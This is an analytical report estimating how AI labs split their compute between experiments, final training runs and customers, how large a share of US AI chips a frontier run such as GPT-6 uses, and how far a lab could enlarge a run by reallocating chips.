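Utilization and price are both uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilization for pre-training, and the same range of prices as for GPT-4.5. The run in this example costs $12 million with the most favorable values and $56 million with the least favorable. To combine the uncertainties, they drew 50,000 random sets of values and calculated the cost for each. In each draw, they applied one utilization (for a given type of training) and one price to all of a company's models, since both depend largely on market conditions at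 the time. Errors in these two inputs therefore don't cancel out across a company's models.

They compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later, because a lab pays for a model's development months before release.

| Company | Spending period | Models counted | Development spending | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | Released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% |
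| MiniMax | Fourth quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | Released in 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | Released from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is higher largely because of a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. The 12.2 percent figure is a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. If Hailuo took a third of development spending, in line with its share of revenue, the figure for the company's other models would be about 18 percent.

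The spending totals have problems too. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's development spending as $141 million over four quarters, but Epoch AI gives $142 million for only the last three of those quarters. If the shorter period is right, the four-quarter total was higher and the share spent on final runs was lower. Z.ai's two totals imply that its spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next, a jump steep enough to suggest that they don't count the same costs. Z.ai's total also leaves out hardware it owns.

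Despite these problems, the figures from the two Chinese companies make it less likely that OpenAI's low share was a fluke, but they are weaker evidence about why labs differ. A company behind the frontier can copy what worked elsewhere, so it should need fewer experiments and devote more of its development compute to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share, however, is close to OpenAI's.

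### Larger reinforcement-learning runs

OpenAI's 9.6 percent figure is for 2024, though Denain and Wu were still using it in March 2026. Since 2024, labs have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, the form of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, added only 1 to 30 percent to the compute used to train the underlying model.

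Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pre-training because generating the model's attempts makes poor use of the chips. Denain and Wu put its utilization at 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. If a lab used as many FLOP for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, reinforcement learning would cost 2.3 times as much as pre-training at the middle of the first range and about seven times as much at the middle of the second. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 had included a reinforcement learning stage of that size within the same budget, they would have taken about 30 percent of development spending in the first case and about 80 percent in the second. The 80 percent figure is hard to believe because it would leave so little for experiments.

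Development budgets have grown as well. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year. If its development spending grew as fast, the cost of final runs had to triple each year just to keep the same share. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that goes to development, a tenth of that half would be $2.5 billion, about five times what final runs cost in 2024. Reinforcement learning experiments have presumably become more expensive too, which would hold down the share of final runs.

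A range of 10 to 30 percent for 2026 allows for a large increase in reinforcement learning without assuming that final runs have crowded out experiments. The true share could be lower in a year without a major new model.

### From dollars to chips

Spending is a poor measure of how much computation a lab performs. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix failed jobs. If OpenAI's final runs in 2024 achieved 35 percent utilization and its other development work 20 percent, final runs took 9.6 percent of the money but about 16 percent of the FLOP. A final run with a lot of reinforcement learning could instead have lower utilization than the other development work.

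Under a construction freeze, though, chip time is the scarce resource. A lab's split of spending matches its split of chip time fairly well if it pays about the same per chip-hour for all its work. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid a premium for short-term compute, so whichever use got that compute took a larger share of spending than of chip time.

The accounts will also become harder to compare over time. Anthropic used to buy mostly cloud services and record the cost as capacity became available. It increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time, as Strauss and O'Reilly explain. They also point out that the company doesn't disclose how much of its contracted capacity is in use, or how much text and other data its models process for customers. Either figure would help outsiders check an estimate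 of the compute split based on spending.

Free users are another source of error, especially for OpenAI. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and many of them pay nothing. A company might record the compute they use as a cost of revenue, or as marketing, on the reasoning that free accounts attract paying customers. An inference estimate based on gross margin, like Epoch AI's for Anthropic, leaves out any compute recorded as marketing. Counting all the remaining compute as development would then overstate development's share.

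The error is probably small for Anthropic in 2025, because the published accounts allow for at most about $1 billion of compute outside Epoch AI's two categories. It could be larger for OpenAI. If $3 billion of OpenAI's 2025 marketing budget paid for free users' compute, and serving paying customers cost half of revenue, development's share of compute was 42 percent instead of 60 percent.

Besides reinforcement learning, development compute includes the inference used to write synthetic data (training material for other models) and to run coding agents for a lab's own staff. Epoch AI counts reinforcement learning for a released model as part of the final run, but counts synthetic data as other development. A lab that replaced some reinforcement learning with training on synthetic data could therefore lower its apparent final-run share even if its chips were doing much the same work. Similarly,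 if a lab trains a very large model only to help train smaller ones and never releases it, that run doesn't count as final, even though it needs as many chips as a frontier training run.

Work by AI agents inside the labs is likely to grow, but it would take very heavy use to make up most of the compute bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Sacra describes a biology project in which about 950 Claude agents processed 210 million tokens (small pieces of text or other data) in 21 hours. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for its Fable 5.1 model, those tokens would cost $10,500. Running a thousand such projects every day for a year would cost just under $4 billion at that price, and probably less than $1 billion at Anthropic's own cost. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion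 on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

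## What share of US compute does a frontier training run use?

A frontier training run in 2026 probably occupies about 2 percent of the AI chips running in the United States while it lasts, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6 percent. There are two ways to estimate this share. The top-down method is to start with all the country's running chips and narrow the total to those used for final training runs, based mostly on lab spending. The bottom-up method is to start with a particular run and work out how many chips it needed.

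The top-down method gives an average over a year, while the bottom-up method gives a run's share while it lasts, which determines how much more compute the run could take. A lab that uses 2 percent of the country's chips for a single four-month run averages 0.7 percent over the year. If five labs each did this, their final runs would average 3.3 percent over the year, and would use 10 percent for four months if all five trained at once.

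### From the labs' budgets to chips

The top-down method multiplies three shares:

final runs' share of running chips = labs' share of running chips × development's share of the labs' compute × final runs' share of development

At the end of 2025, the five frontier labs had about 38 percent of the world's running chips, if 16 million H100e were running. Development took half to three quarters of a lab's compute, and final runs took about a tenth of development compute at OpenAI in 2024. At that ratio, final runs used 5 to 7 percent of a lab's compute, or 1.9 to 2.7 percent of the world's running chips, averaged over a year. If only 12 million H100e were running, the labs had 51 percent of them, and final runs used 2.6 to 3.6 percent.

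The same calculation gives 2.8 to 3.9 percent for the United States, where the labs had about 55 percent of the running chips.

These results assume that labs still divide their development compute as OpenAI did in 2024. The range of 10 to 30 percent for 2026 has a geometric mean of 17 percent. If development takes 60 percent of the labs' compute, final runs use 5.6 percent of the chips running in the United States (55% × 60% × 17%). The table shows how much that result changes when one input varies and the other two stay fixed.

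| Input | Range | Final runs' share of US chips |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' share of US chips | 40–70% | 4.1–7.1% |
| Development's share of the labs' compute | 50–75% | 4.7–7.0% |
| Final runs' share of development | 10–30% | 3.3–9.9% |

The last input matters most and has the weakest evidence. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the combined range is about 3 to 11 percent. The labs' share of US chips has probably risen during 2026, but even a rise to 65 percent would add only one percentage point to the central estimate.

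That is the total for five labs. OpenAI's part can be estimated from its share of US compute in mid-2026, when GPT-6 was probably in training. If OpenAI's capacity was on course to quadruple again during the year, it had about 3.5 million H100e by then, about 3.1 million of them in the United States. Assuming steady growth between the estimates for the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, about 16 million H100e were running in the country, so OpenAI had 19 percent of them. With half of that going to development and 17 percent of development going to final runs, OpenAI's final runs used an average of 1.6 percent of US capacity.

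A yearly average understates how many chips the largest run uses while it is under way, because labs do much of their final training in a few months. In 2024, GPT-4.5 accounted for about four fifths of OpenAI's spending on final runs and took about a third of a year, so it used chips at 2.4 times the average rate for final training. If 2026 follows the same pattern, OpenAI's largest run would use 3.9 percent of US chips. The figure would be 2.3 percent if final runs took only a tenth of development, as in 2024.

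OpenAI's power disclosures suggest that GPT-4.5 took a larger share of the company's compute than the spending figures imply. Epoch AI converts the disclosures to 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024, which implies about 200,000 in mid-2024. The middle estimate for GPT-4.5's cluster, 63,000 H100s, is nearly a third of that. OpenAI's $6.8 billion compute bill would have covered about 370,000 H100s for the whole year at $2.12 per hour each, which makes GPT-4.5's share about a sixth. If OpenAI again committed a third of its compute to one run in mid-2026, the run would use 6 percent of the chips running in the United States.

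### From a run's size to chips

The bottom-up method rearranges the formula for total training compute:

chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × seconds)

A training run's share of US compute depends on its total FLOP, which labs rarely publish. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to estimate it. If a developer reveals enough about a model's design, outsiders can count the operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of training data, two to produce an output and four to work out how to correct it. When the design is secret but the hardware is known, they can multiply the number of chips by their speed, running time and utilization, which is typically 30 to 50 percent for large runs. As a last resort, they can infer training compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between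 the two in models whose compute is known.

The conversion from FLOP to cost seems to work reasonably well where outsiders can check it. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 35 percent utilization and $2 per H100-hour, that comes to $53 million. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic said the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model.

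For newer models the evidence is thin. Epoch AI's table gives no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If that run lasted 100 days at 35 percent of an H100's 16-bit peak, it needed:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.35 × 8.64 million) ≈ 167,000 H100s

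That is 60 percent of the 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, so the estimate is at least physically plausible. If the American stock tripled over that year as the world's did, about 4.4 million H100e were running in the United States in spring 2025, and training Grok 4 would have used almost 4 percent of them.

Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 estimate "speculative", meaning the true value could be up to 31 times higher or lower (at 90 percent confidence). The label reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the label suggests. The available hardware also rules out most of the upper range. A run 31 times as large would have needed 5.2 million H100s for 100 days, more than the entire US had. Using all of Colossus 1 at its full size for 100 days, xAI could have reached about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run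 could easily have been much smaller than estimated, but it could not have been many times larger without taking much longer.

The other inputs matter less than the total FLOP. The run would have needed 117,000 H100s at 50 percent utilization and 195,000 at 30 percent. If it lasted 165 days, the longest duration Epoch AI considered likely for GPT-4.5, it would have needed 101,000.

Labs can partly choose how long a training run lasts. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI's analysis of 38 large models, but labs with enough chips can also train faster. Lee (2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*) calculated that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so that site could have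 trained Grok 4 in about five weeks. The run would have used the same total computation as in the 100-day case, but nearly three times as many chips.

Reinforcement learning could considerably raise the number of chips a training run needs. If half of Grok 4's FLOP went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the run would have needed 376,000 H100s to finish in 100 days. Colossus 1 had too few chips for that, so the run would have taken at least 134 days. Total FLOP is therefore a poor guide to chip use for models with a lot of post-training, unless the estimate accounts for the low utilization.

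### Converting to H100-equivalents

Epoch AI defines an H100e by 8-bit speed, but its training totals count every operation equally, whether the chip performed it at 8, 16 or 32 bits. Converting Grok 4's 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to chips at the H100's 8-bit speed gives 84,000, half the earlier answer. That would be right only if the run used 8-bit arithmetic throughout and achieved the same utilization.

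It is safer to calculate the number of chips at the precision the run used, then convert those chips to H100e. If Grok 4 trained at 16 bits on 167,000 H100s, it occupied 167,000 H100e of the national stock. The faster 8-bit circuits in those chips were idle, but nobody else could use them.

Labs seldom say which precision they used. Some runs now do much of their arithmetic at 8 bits, though the speedup in practice may be less than twofold. Denain and Wu credited the one 8-bit run in their sample, MiniMax-M2, with about 1.5 times the 16-bit peak speed. At that speed, Grok 4 would have needed 109,000 H100s. Nvidia's new Rubin chips will complicate the conversion, because their 8-bit speed is more than four times their 16-bit speed. A fleet of Rubins will count as far more H100e than it can deliver in a 16-bit run.

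### GPT-6's chips

For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, the approximate number of chips is public, so the share doesn't depend on an estimate of total FLOP. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) reports that the model's training was the largest job in OpenAI's history and that pretraining used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) attributes the number to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and describes the hardware as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell NVL72, a rack that links 72 GPUs. The number must refer to GPUs, not racks, because 100,000 racks would provide about 18 million H100e, more than the whole country had running.

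Each of these GPUs equals about 2.5 H100e, so 100,000 of them provide about 250,000 H100e. That was 1.6 percent of the AI compute running in the United States in mid-2026. If pretraining was in the spring, when about 13 million H100e were running, the share was 1.9 percent.

"More than 100,000" could mean 150,000, which would raise the mid-2026 share to 2.3 percent. The number also covers only pretraining, and post-training may have used more chips. But each Blackwell GPU has two dies, and if Brockman was counting dies, the share was only 0.8 percent.

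The cluster was about 7 percent of the 3.5 million H100e that OpenAI probably had by then, a much smaller share than GPT-4.5 used, which was between a sixth and a third. Pretraining on these chips for 100 days would cost about $1.2 billion at $2 per H100e-hour. That is about 5 percent of development spending if OpenAI devotes half of its $50 billion compute budget for 2026 to development. Post-training and the company's other models could bring final runs to 10 percent or somewhat more, but 30 percent looks too high for OpenAI unless the post-training was very large.

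In the same 100 days, at 35 percent utilization, the cluster could perform about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 16 bits or 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> at 8 bits. That is 1.5 to 3 times Grok 4's estimated total, but well below the long-run trend. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest run would have reached 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by September 2026. A run that large would need about 1.1 million H100s for 100 days at 16 bits, or 6.5 percent of the chips running in the United States. No lab has disclosed one, but most labs disclose nothing about their runs.

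We also can't infer the size of a lab's largest run from the size of its largest data center, because several runs can share a site. In April 2026, Elon Musk listed seven models in training at once on Colossus 2, according to *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once*, a post by the Tesla accessory seller BASENOR. One was an image generator, and the other six were language models with between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size when developers enlarge the dataset in proportion, so the largest model would need about 70 percent of the total compute for the six language models.

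### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and what followed

The largest run's share of US chips can fall even when a lab is rapidly adding compute. OpenAI released GPT-5, its new flagship, in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, but GPT-5's final training run was almost certainly smaller. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. GPT-4.5 would have used about 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than three times as much, if it was trained on 63,000 H100s for 122 days at 35 percent utilization.

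OpenAI did not lack chips, since its capacity quadrupled during 2025 and its spending on development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). At $2 per H100-hour and 35 percent utilization, GPT-5's final run cost a little over $100 million. That was about 1 percent of the year's spending on development compute, compared with 8 percent for GPT-4.5 in 2024. Low utilization in reinforcement learning could have doubled or tripled the cost, but the share would still have been below 4 percent.

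Epoch AI attributes the change to a new way of training reasoning models, which made post-training far more productive. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, a lab could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, it could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. The saving varies by benchmark and the estimate rests on limited data, but even a much smaller saving would have made another run on GPT-4.5's scale a poor use of chips.

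OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more high-quality training tasks and more experiments on a slower, more expensive model. Competitors, particularly Anthropic, whose models were better at coding, were also pressuring OpenAI to release something soon. A smaller model let OpenAI get most of the benefit in the time available.

Other labs made similar choices, and in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Grok 4 was a partial exception. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any previous model, but evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other labs had found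 through experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that a large run is worthwhile only if the lab has done those experiments first.

Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be short because post-training had started with so little compute. By one estimate, labs could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it began at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training compute would double the compute for the whole run, so further progress would again require much larger runs. In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest run supports that prediction.

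| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips during the run (H100e) | US chips running (H100e) | Share of US chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 63,000 (40,000–100,000) | 1.9 million | 3% (2–5%) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 167,000 | 4.4 million | 4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 22,000 | 5 million | 0.4% |
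| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 0.8–1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 250,000 | 13–16 million | 1.6–1.9% |

The table assumes 100-day runs at 35 percent utilization and 16-bit precision. The exceptions are GPT-4.5's run, which is 122 days, and the upper figure for GPT-6's compute, which is for 8-bit training. The US compute stock before the end of 2025 is extrapolated backwards by assuming it tripled each year. This estimate is particularly uncertain for 2024, when GPT-4.5 was in training.

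Training GPT-6 took about four times as many H100e as training GPT-4.5, but a smaller share of the US stock, because that stock had grown about sevenfold or more. The construction boom has therefore given training runs more room to grow than they had in 2024.

### Comparing the two methods

OpenAI's largest run in 2026 used an estimated 2.3 to 3.9 percent of US chips by the top-down method, and 1.6 to 1.9 percent based on GPT-6's chip count. The gap is small given how rough the inputs are, and it is smallest if final runs take about a tenth of development spending. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the top-down method assumes that one model dominated OpenAI's final training, as in 2024, although the company also released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in 2026. The chip count also excludes any extra hardware used for GPT-6's post-training.

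The two methods use largely independent evidence for 2026, since one relies on budgets and total capacity and the other on OpenAI's own count of its chips. The evidence is less independent for 2024 because Epoch AI calculated the cost of GPT-4.5 from its estimated cluster, so an error in the cluster's size would shift both results in the same direction.

The compute used by all developers can also be estimated roughly from the bottom up, by counting large models. Epoch AI projected that about 30 models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would exist by the start of 2027, the first being Grok 3. An H100 running all year at 35 percent of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If developers trained all 30 models in the United States during 2026, at an average of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they would need about 820,000 H100e for the full year, or 5 percent of the mid-year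 stock. At the minimum of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP each, they would need 1.7 percent. Counting every model in one year and one country raises these estimates, while leaving out smaller models and ignoring the low utilization of reinforcement learning lowers them. They are still close to the top-down estimate of 3 to 11 percent for the five labs.

For a single run, 2 percent of US compute is a reasonable central value, because GPT-6's pretraining used a little less than that and the top-down estimates are somewhat higher. The low value of 1 percent allows for a smaller GPT-6 cluster, or for a run of the same size later in the year, when more chips are in operation. The high value of 6 percent covers a lab that committed a third of its compute to one run, as OpenAI may have done for GPT-4.5, or an undisclosed run whose size matches the long-term growth trend. 3DM reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's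 chief executive, has suggested OpenAI's next run could use 400,000 GPUs. If those were Blackwell chips, they would make up about 4 percent of the stock expected at the end of 2026.

In mid-2026, these three values corresponded to about 160,000, 320,000 and 960,000 H100e.

| Share of US running chips, mid-2026 | Low | Central | High | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frontier run, while it lasts | 1% | 2% | 6% | Number of chips in the run |
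| OpenAI's final runs, yearly average | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.4% | Final runs' share of development |
| Five labs' final runs, yearly average | 3% | 6% | 11% | Final runs' share of development |

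## How much could a lab take from its own experiments and customers?

A lab like OpenAI could probably make its largest training run three to seven times bigger with chips it already controls, if those chips could all work on one job. About half of the increase would come from experiments and the rest from customers and idle machines.

This estimate is based on OpenAI in mid-2026, when it probably had 3.1 million H100e in the United States. Pretraining GPT-6 took about 250,000 H100e, or 8 percent of that. The table divides the other 92 percent to fit the spending evidence, which suggests a roughly even split between development and customers. The idle share comes from an illustrative example in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). The split between free and paying users and the amounts a lab could move are guesses.

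| Source | Share of the lab's compute | Movable to one run | H100e | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | 7% | 1–3% | 30,000–90,000 | Days to weeks |
| Quiet hours in customer service | Up to 12%, included in the next two rows | 2–6% | 60,000–190,000 | Days |
| Free users | 10% | 2–5% | 60,000–160,000 | Days |
| Paying customers | 30% | 3–9% | 90,000–280,000 | Days to months |
| Experiments and other development | 45% | 11–22% | 340,000–680,000 | Days to weeks |

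Including the 8 percent that GPT-6 already used, the run could take 27 to 53 percent of the lab's American compute, or 0.8 to 1.6 million H100e. That was 5 to 10 percent of all the AI chips running in the country. GPT-4.5 may have used nearly a third of OpenAI's compute in 2024, so there is a precedent for the lower end of the range but not for the upper end.

### Idle chips and quiet hours

Larsen and Dean's idle category includes spare chips kept to replace failed ones, machines that are down, and new racks that haven't started work. If 7% of OpenAI's American compute were idle in this sense, that would be about 220,000 H100e, nearly enough to pretrain GPT-6 again, but most of it would be hard to use. Larger runs need more spares, and a lab that kept fewer would lose more training time whenever chips failed. Broken machines need repairs before they can be used. Estimates of running chips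 mostly exclude the new racks, and a strict freeze might keep them switched off.

Serving customers also leaves chips underused for part of the day. Demand spikes when people are awake, while training is continuous, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A lab needs enough chips for its busiest hour. If average demand is 70 percent of the peak, then 30 percent of the serving chips' time is free, which is 12 percent of all chip-time at a lab that sets aside 40 percent of its compute for customers. The free share is smaller when customers are spread across many time zones.

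A pretraining run can't easily use chips that are free only at night, because customers need them back every morning. Small experiments can use them, and so can the part of reinforcement learning in which a model generates attempts at tasks. A lab could do more of this work at night and give the training run the chips that used to do it during the day. Researchers would wait longer for results, and the lab would have fewer spare chips when demand rose unexpectedly.

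Lowering peak customer demand helps a training run more than using idle serving chips in quiet hours, because it frees chips around the clock. In late March 2026, Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up their allowances faster at peak times, and some heavy users hit their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. If such limits cut peak demand by a tenth, a lab could permanently move a tenth of its serving chips to other work.

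### Free users and paying customers

Free users bring in little or no revenue, but cutting their access may not free many chips, because even a billion people asking short questions of a small model may not need very many. If $3 billion of OpenAI's marketing budget paid for free users' compute in 2025, they accounted for 18 percent of the company's compute spending, but the true share could easily be much smaller. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI удалось более чем вдвое снизить стоимость работы ИИ без новых чипов* that by July 2026 software changes had more than halved OpenAI's cost of running its models, and that part of ChatGPT's traffic needed only a few hundred GPUs.

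A lab can cut this use within days without turning anyone away. ChatGPT's default setting already sends each question to one of several models, and OpenAI could send more questions to the one that uses less compute. Some users would get worse answers and leave for a competitor, including people who might later have paid. The lab would also lose training data. In Larsen and Dean's example, 2 percent of the lab's compute serves customers whose conversations are then used for training.

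Paying customers use more compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that serving customers accounted for no more than 38 percent of the company's compute spending in 2025, and no more than 27 percent over the following six months. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, customers and internal use. It can therefore tighten usage limits quickly, although contracts with large customers may take months to change.

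A lab that rations paying customers loses sales and risks losing developers who have built products around its models, who may not return when capacity is available again. The lab also learns less about how its models fail in real work.

Labs hold back some compute that they could sell. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity and that its strategy prioritizes frontier research. Gan infers that Anthropic values an extra chip for research more than the revenue that chip would earn from customers. OpenAI may be moving in the opposite direction. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, December 4, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the company was missing its revenue targets and had told staff to treat revenue growth as their "North Star" before it sells shares to the public. Taking chips from paying customers would be especially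 unwelcome at OpenAI.

More efficient software could free chips for training without rationing, but customers may use up the savings. Gan cites estimates that the short-run price elasticity of demand for tokens is just above one. At that elasticity, if a lab halves its cost and price per token, use will roughly double and the lab will need about as many chips as before. It would have to keep its prices up or its usage limits in place to free any for training.

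### Experiments or a larger final run

Experiments are the largest source of compute that earns no direct revenue, and the lab can stop them without breaking a contract. It would lose out later, because it uses experiments to find the methods that make a large training run worth doing.

If final runs take a tenth of development compute and experiments take the rest, a lab can double the compute for final runs by moving one ninth of its experiment compute to them. The effect of a larger shift depends on how quickly experiments improve training methods and how much that pace depends on compute.

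Suppose experiments make training three times as efficient each year, and the pace of improvement is proportional to the square root of experiment compute. A lab that moves half of its experiment compute to its final training run makes that run 5.5 times as large, but its methods then improve 2.2-fold a year instead of threefold. After a year, its run is worth 12 of today's runs (5.5 × 2.2), compared with 3 if it had kept the old split. A lab that kept the old split would take about five years to catch up. If methods improve tenfold a year under the old split and their pace is proportional to compute, that lab would catch up in about a year and a half.

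On these assumptions, the larger run is so much better that it is puzzling labs don't already train this way. One reason is that a bigger model usually costs more to run for every customer afterwards. Some of the compute counted here as experiments also produces data that the final run needs, so cutting it would hurt the run directly. Progress also comes in jumps, which can quickly make a large run outdated. The reasoning methods behind GPT-5 let OpenAI match earlier performance with perhaps a tenth of the pretraining compute, so a lab that had paused its experiments to train a giant model in 2024 could have regretted it within months.

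Labs can also usually wait for more chips. When capacity doubles or triples every year, a lab can enlarge its next run without cutting experiments. A freeze would remove that option, so cutting experiments for a larger run would be more attractive than it is now.

Recent evidence on reinforcement learning supports a larger final run. Kourabi and Patel (2026) argue in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major capability gains are coming from putting more compute into reinforcement learning. If so, a lab can make further gains by scaling up a method it already has.

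A lab may also have a stock of improvements that it hasn't yet used in a large run. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it would build up if regulators delayed training runs while research continued. A lab with a large overhang could pause many experiments for a few months and still have plenty of new methods to use in the run.

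Future experiments might also need less compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI systems do the research, a shortage of compute might not hold back software progress until a late stage. But those systems also need chips to run on, so a lab would free up less compute than it cut from experiments.

The argument against taking compute from experiments is that labs need compute to discover new methods as well as to use them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its model, algorithms improve through experiments that need compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. The paper describes this assumption as contestable. If the assumption is right, a lab that cuts deeply into the compute for its experiments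 gives up much of its future progress in exchange for one better model.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* considers a period when AI does much of a lab's research. It estimates that a tenfold cut in compute for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs would make that period about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If progress scaled with the square root of compute, it would slow only about threefold. The estimate doesn't separate the effect of cutting experiments from that of the other two cuts, but it suggests that the square-root rule may understate how much cuts slow progress.

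Competition makes it riskier for a lab to take compute from research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. A lab that believes this will be reluctant to cut the research that might achieve it. A larger training run also may not put a lab ahead, since Grok 4's size gave it no clear lead over smaller rivals.

A lab can justify a temporary cut to its experiments much more easily than a permanent one. It benefits from the larger run immediately, while the harm from missed experiments builds up slowly, and it can return the chips when the run ends. So cutting a quarter to a half of experiments for three or four months seems feasible. Doing the same for years would probably leave the lab using aging methods for its large runs.

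### Shifts that labs have already made

In 2026 OpenAI showed that a lab will give up whole products when compute is scarce. By spring it had begun to shut down Sora, its video generator, while its coding assistant Codex had reached four million developers a week. By August it had also scaled back its Atlas browser and a partnership with Disney, and had concentrated compute and staff on Codex, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026), which summarizes a Time cover story. The number of chips involved is not public.

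That compute went from one product to another, and Anthropic's peak-hour limits also protected service for other customers. In the same Time story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company's pretraining research had fallen behind where it wanted to be. So the best-documented shifts show that labs can move chips quickly but are weak evidence that labs would move them to a final training run.

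The share of its chips that OpenAI gives to a single run fell from at least a sixth for GPT-4.5 to perhaps 3 percent for GPT-5, then rose again with GPT-6. The GPT-5 estimate assumes that OpenAI had about 800,000 H100e at the time. Much of the fall came from growth in OpenAI's total capacity. Still, OpenAI recently gave one run a sixth or more of its chips, so it could presumably do so again.

### The AI Futures Project's proposal

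In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy, suggested moving compute in the opposite direction. Larsen and Dean want labs to shift chips away from research that makes AI more capable, and toward customers and safety work. They illustrate this with two versions of a lab's accounts:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
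| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These shares are illustrative and don't describe any real lab. The columns fall slightly short of 100 percent, presumably because of rounding. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress once AI improves itself) by a year.

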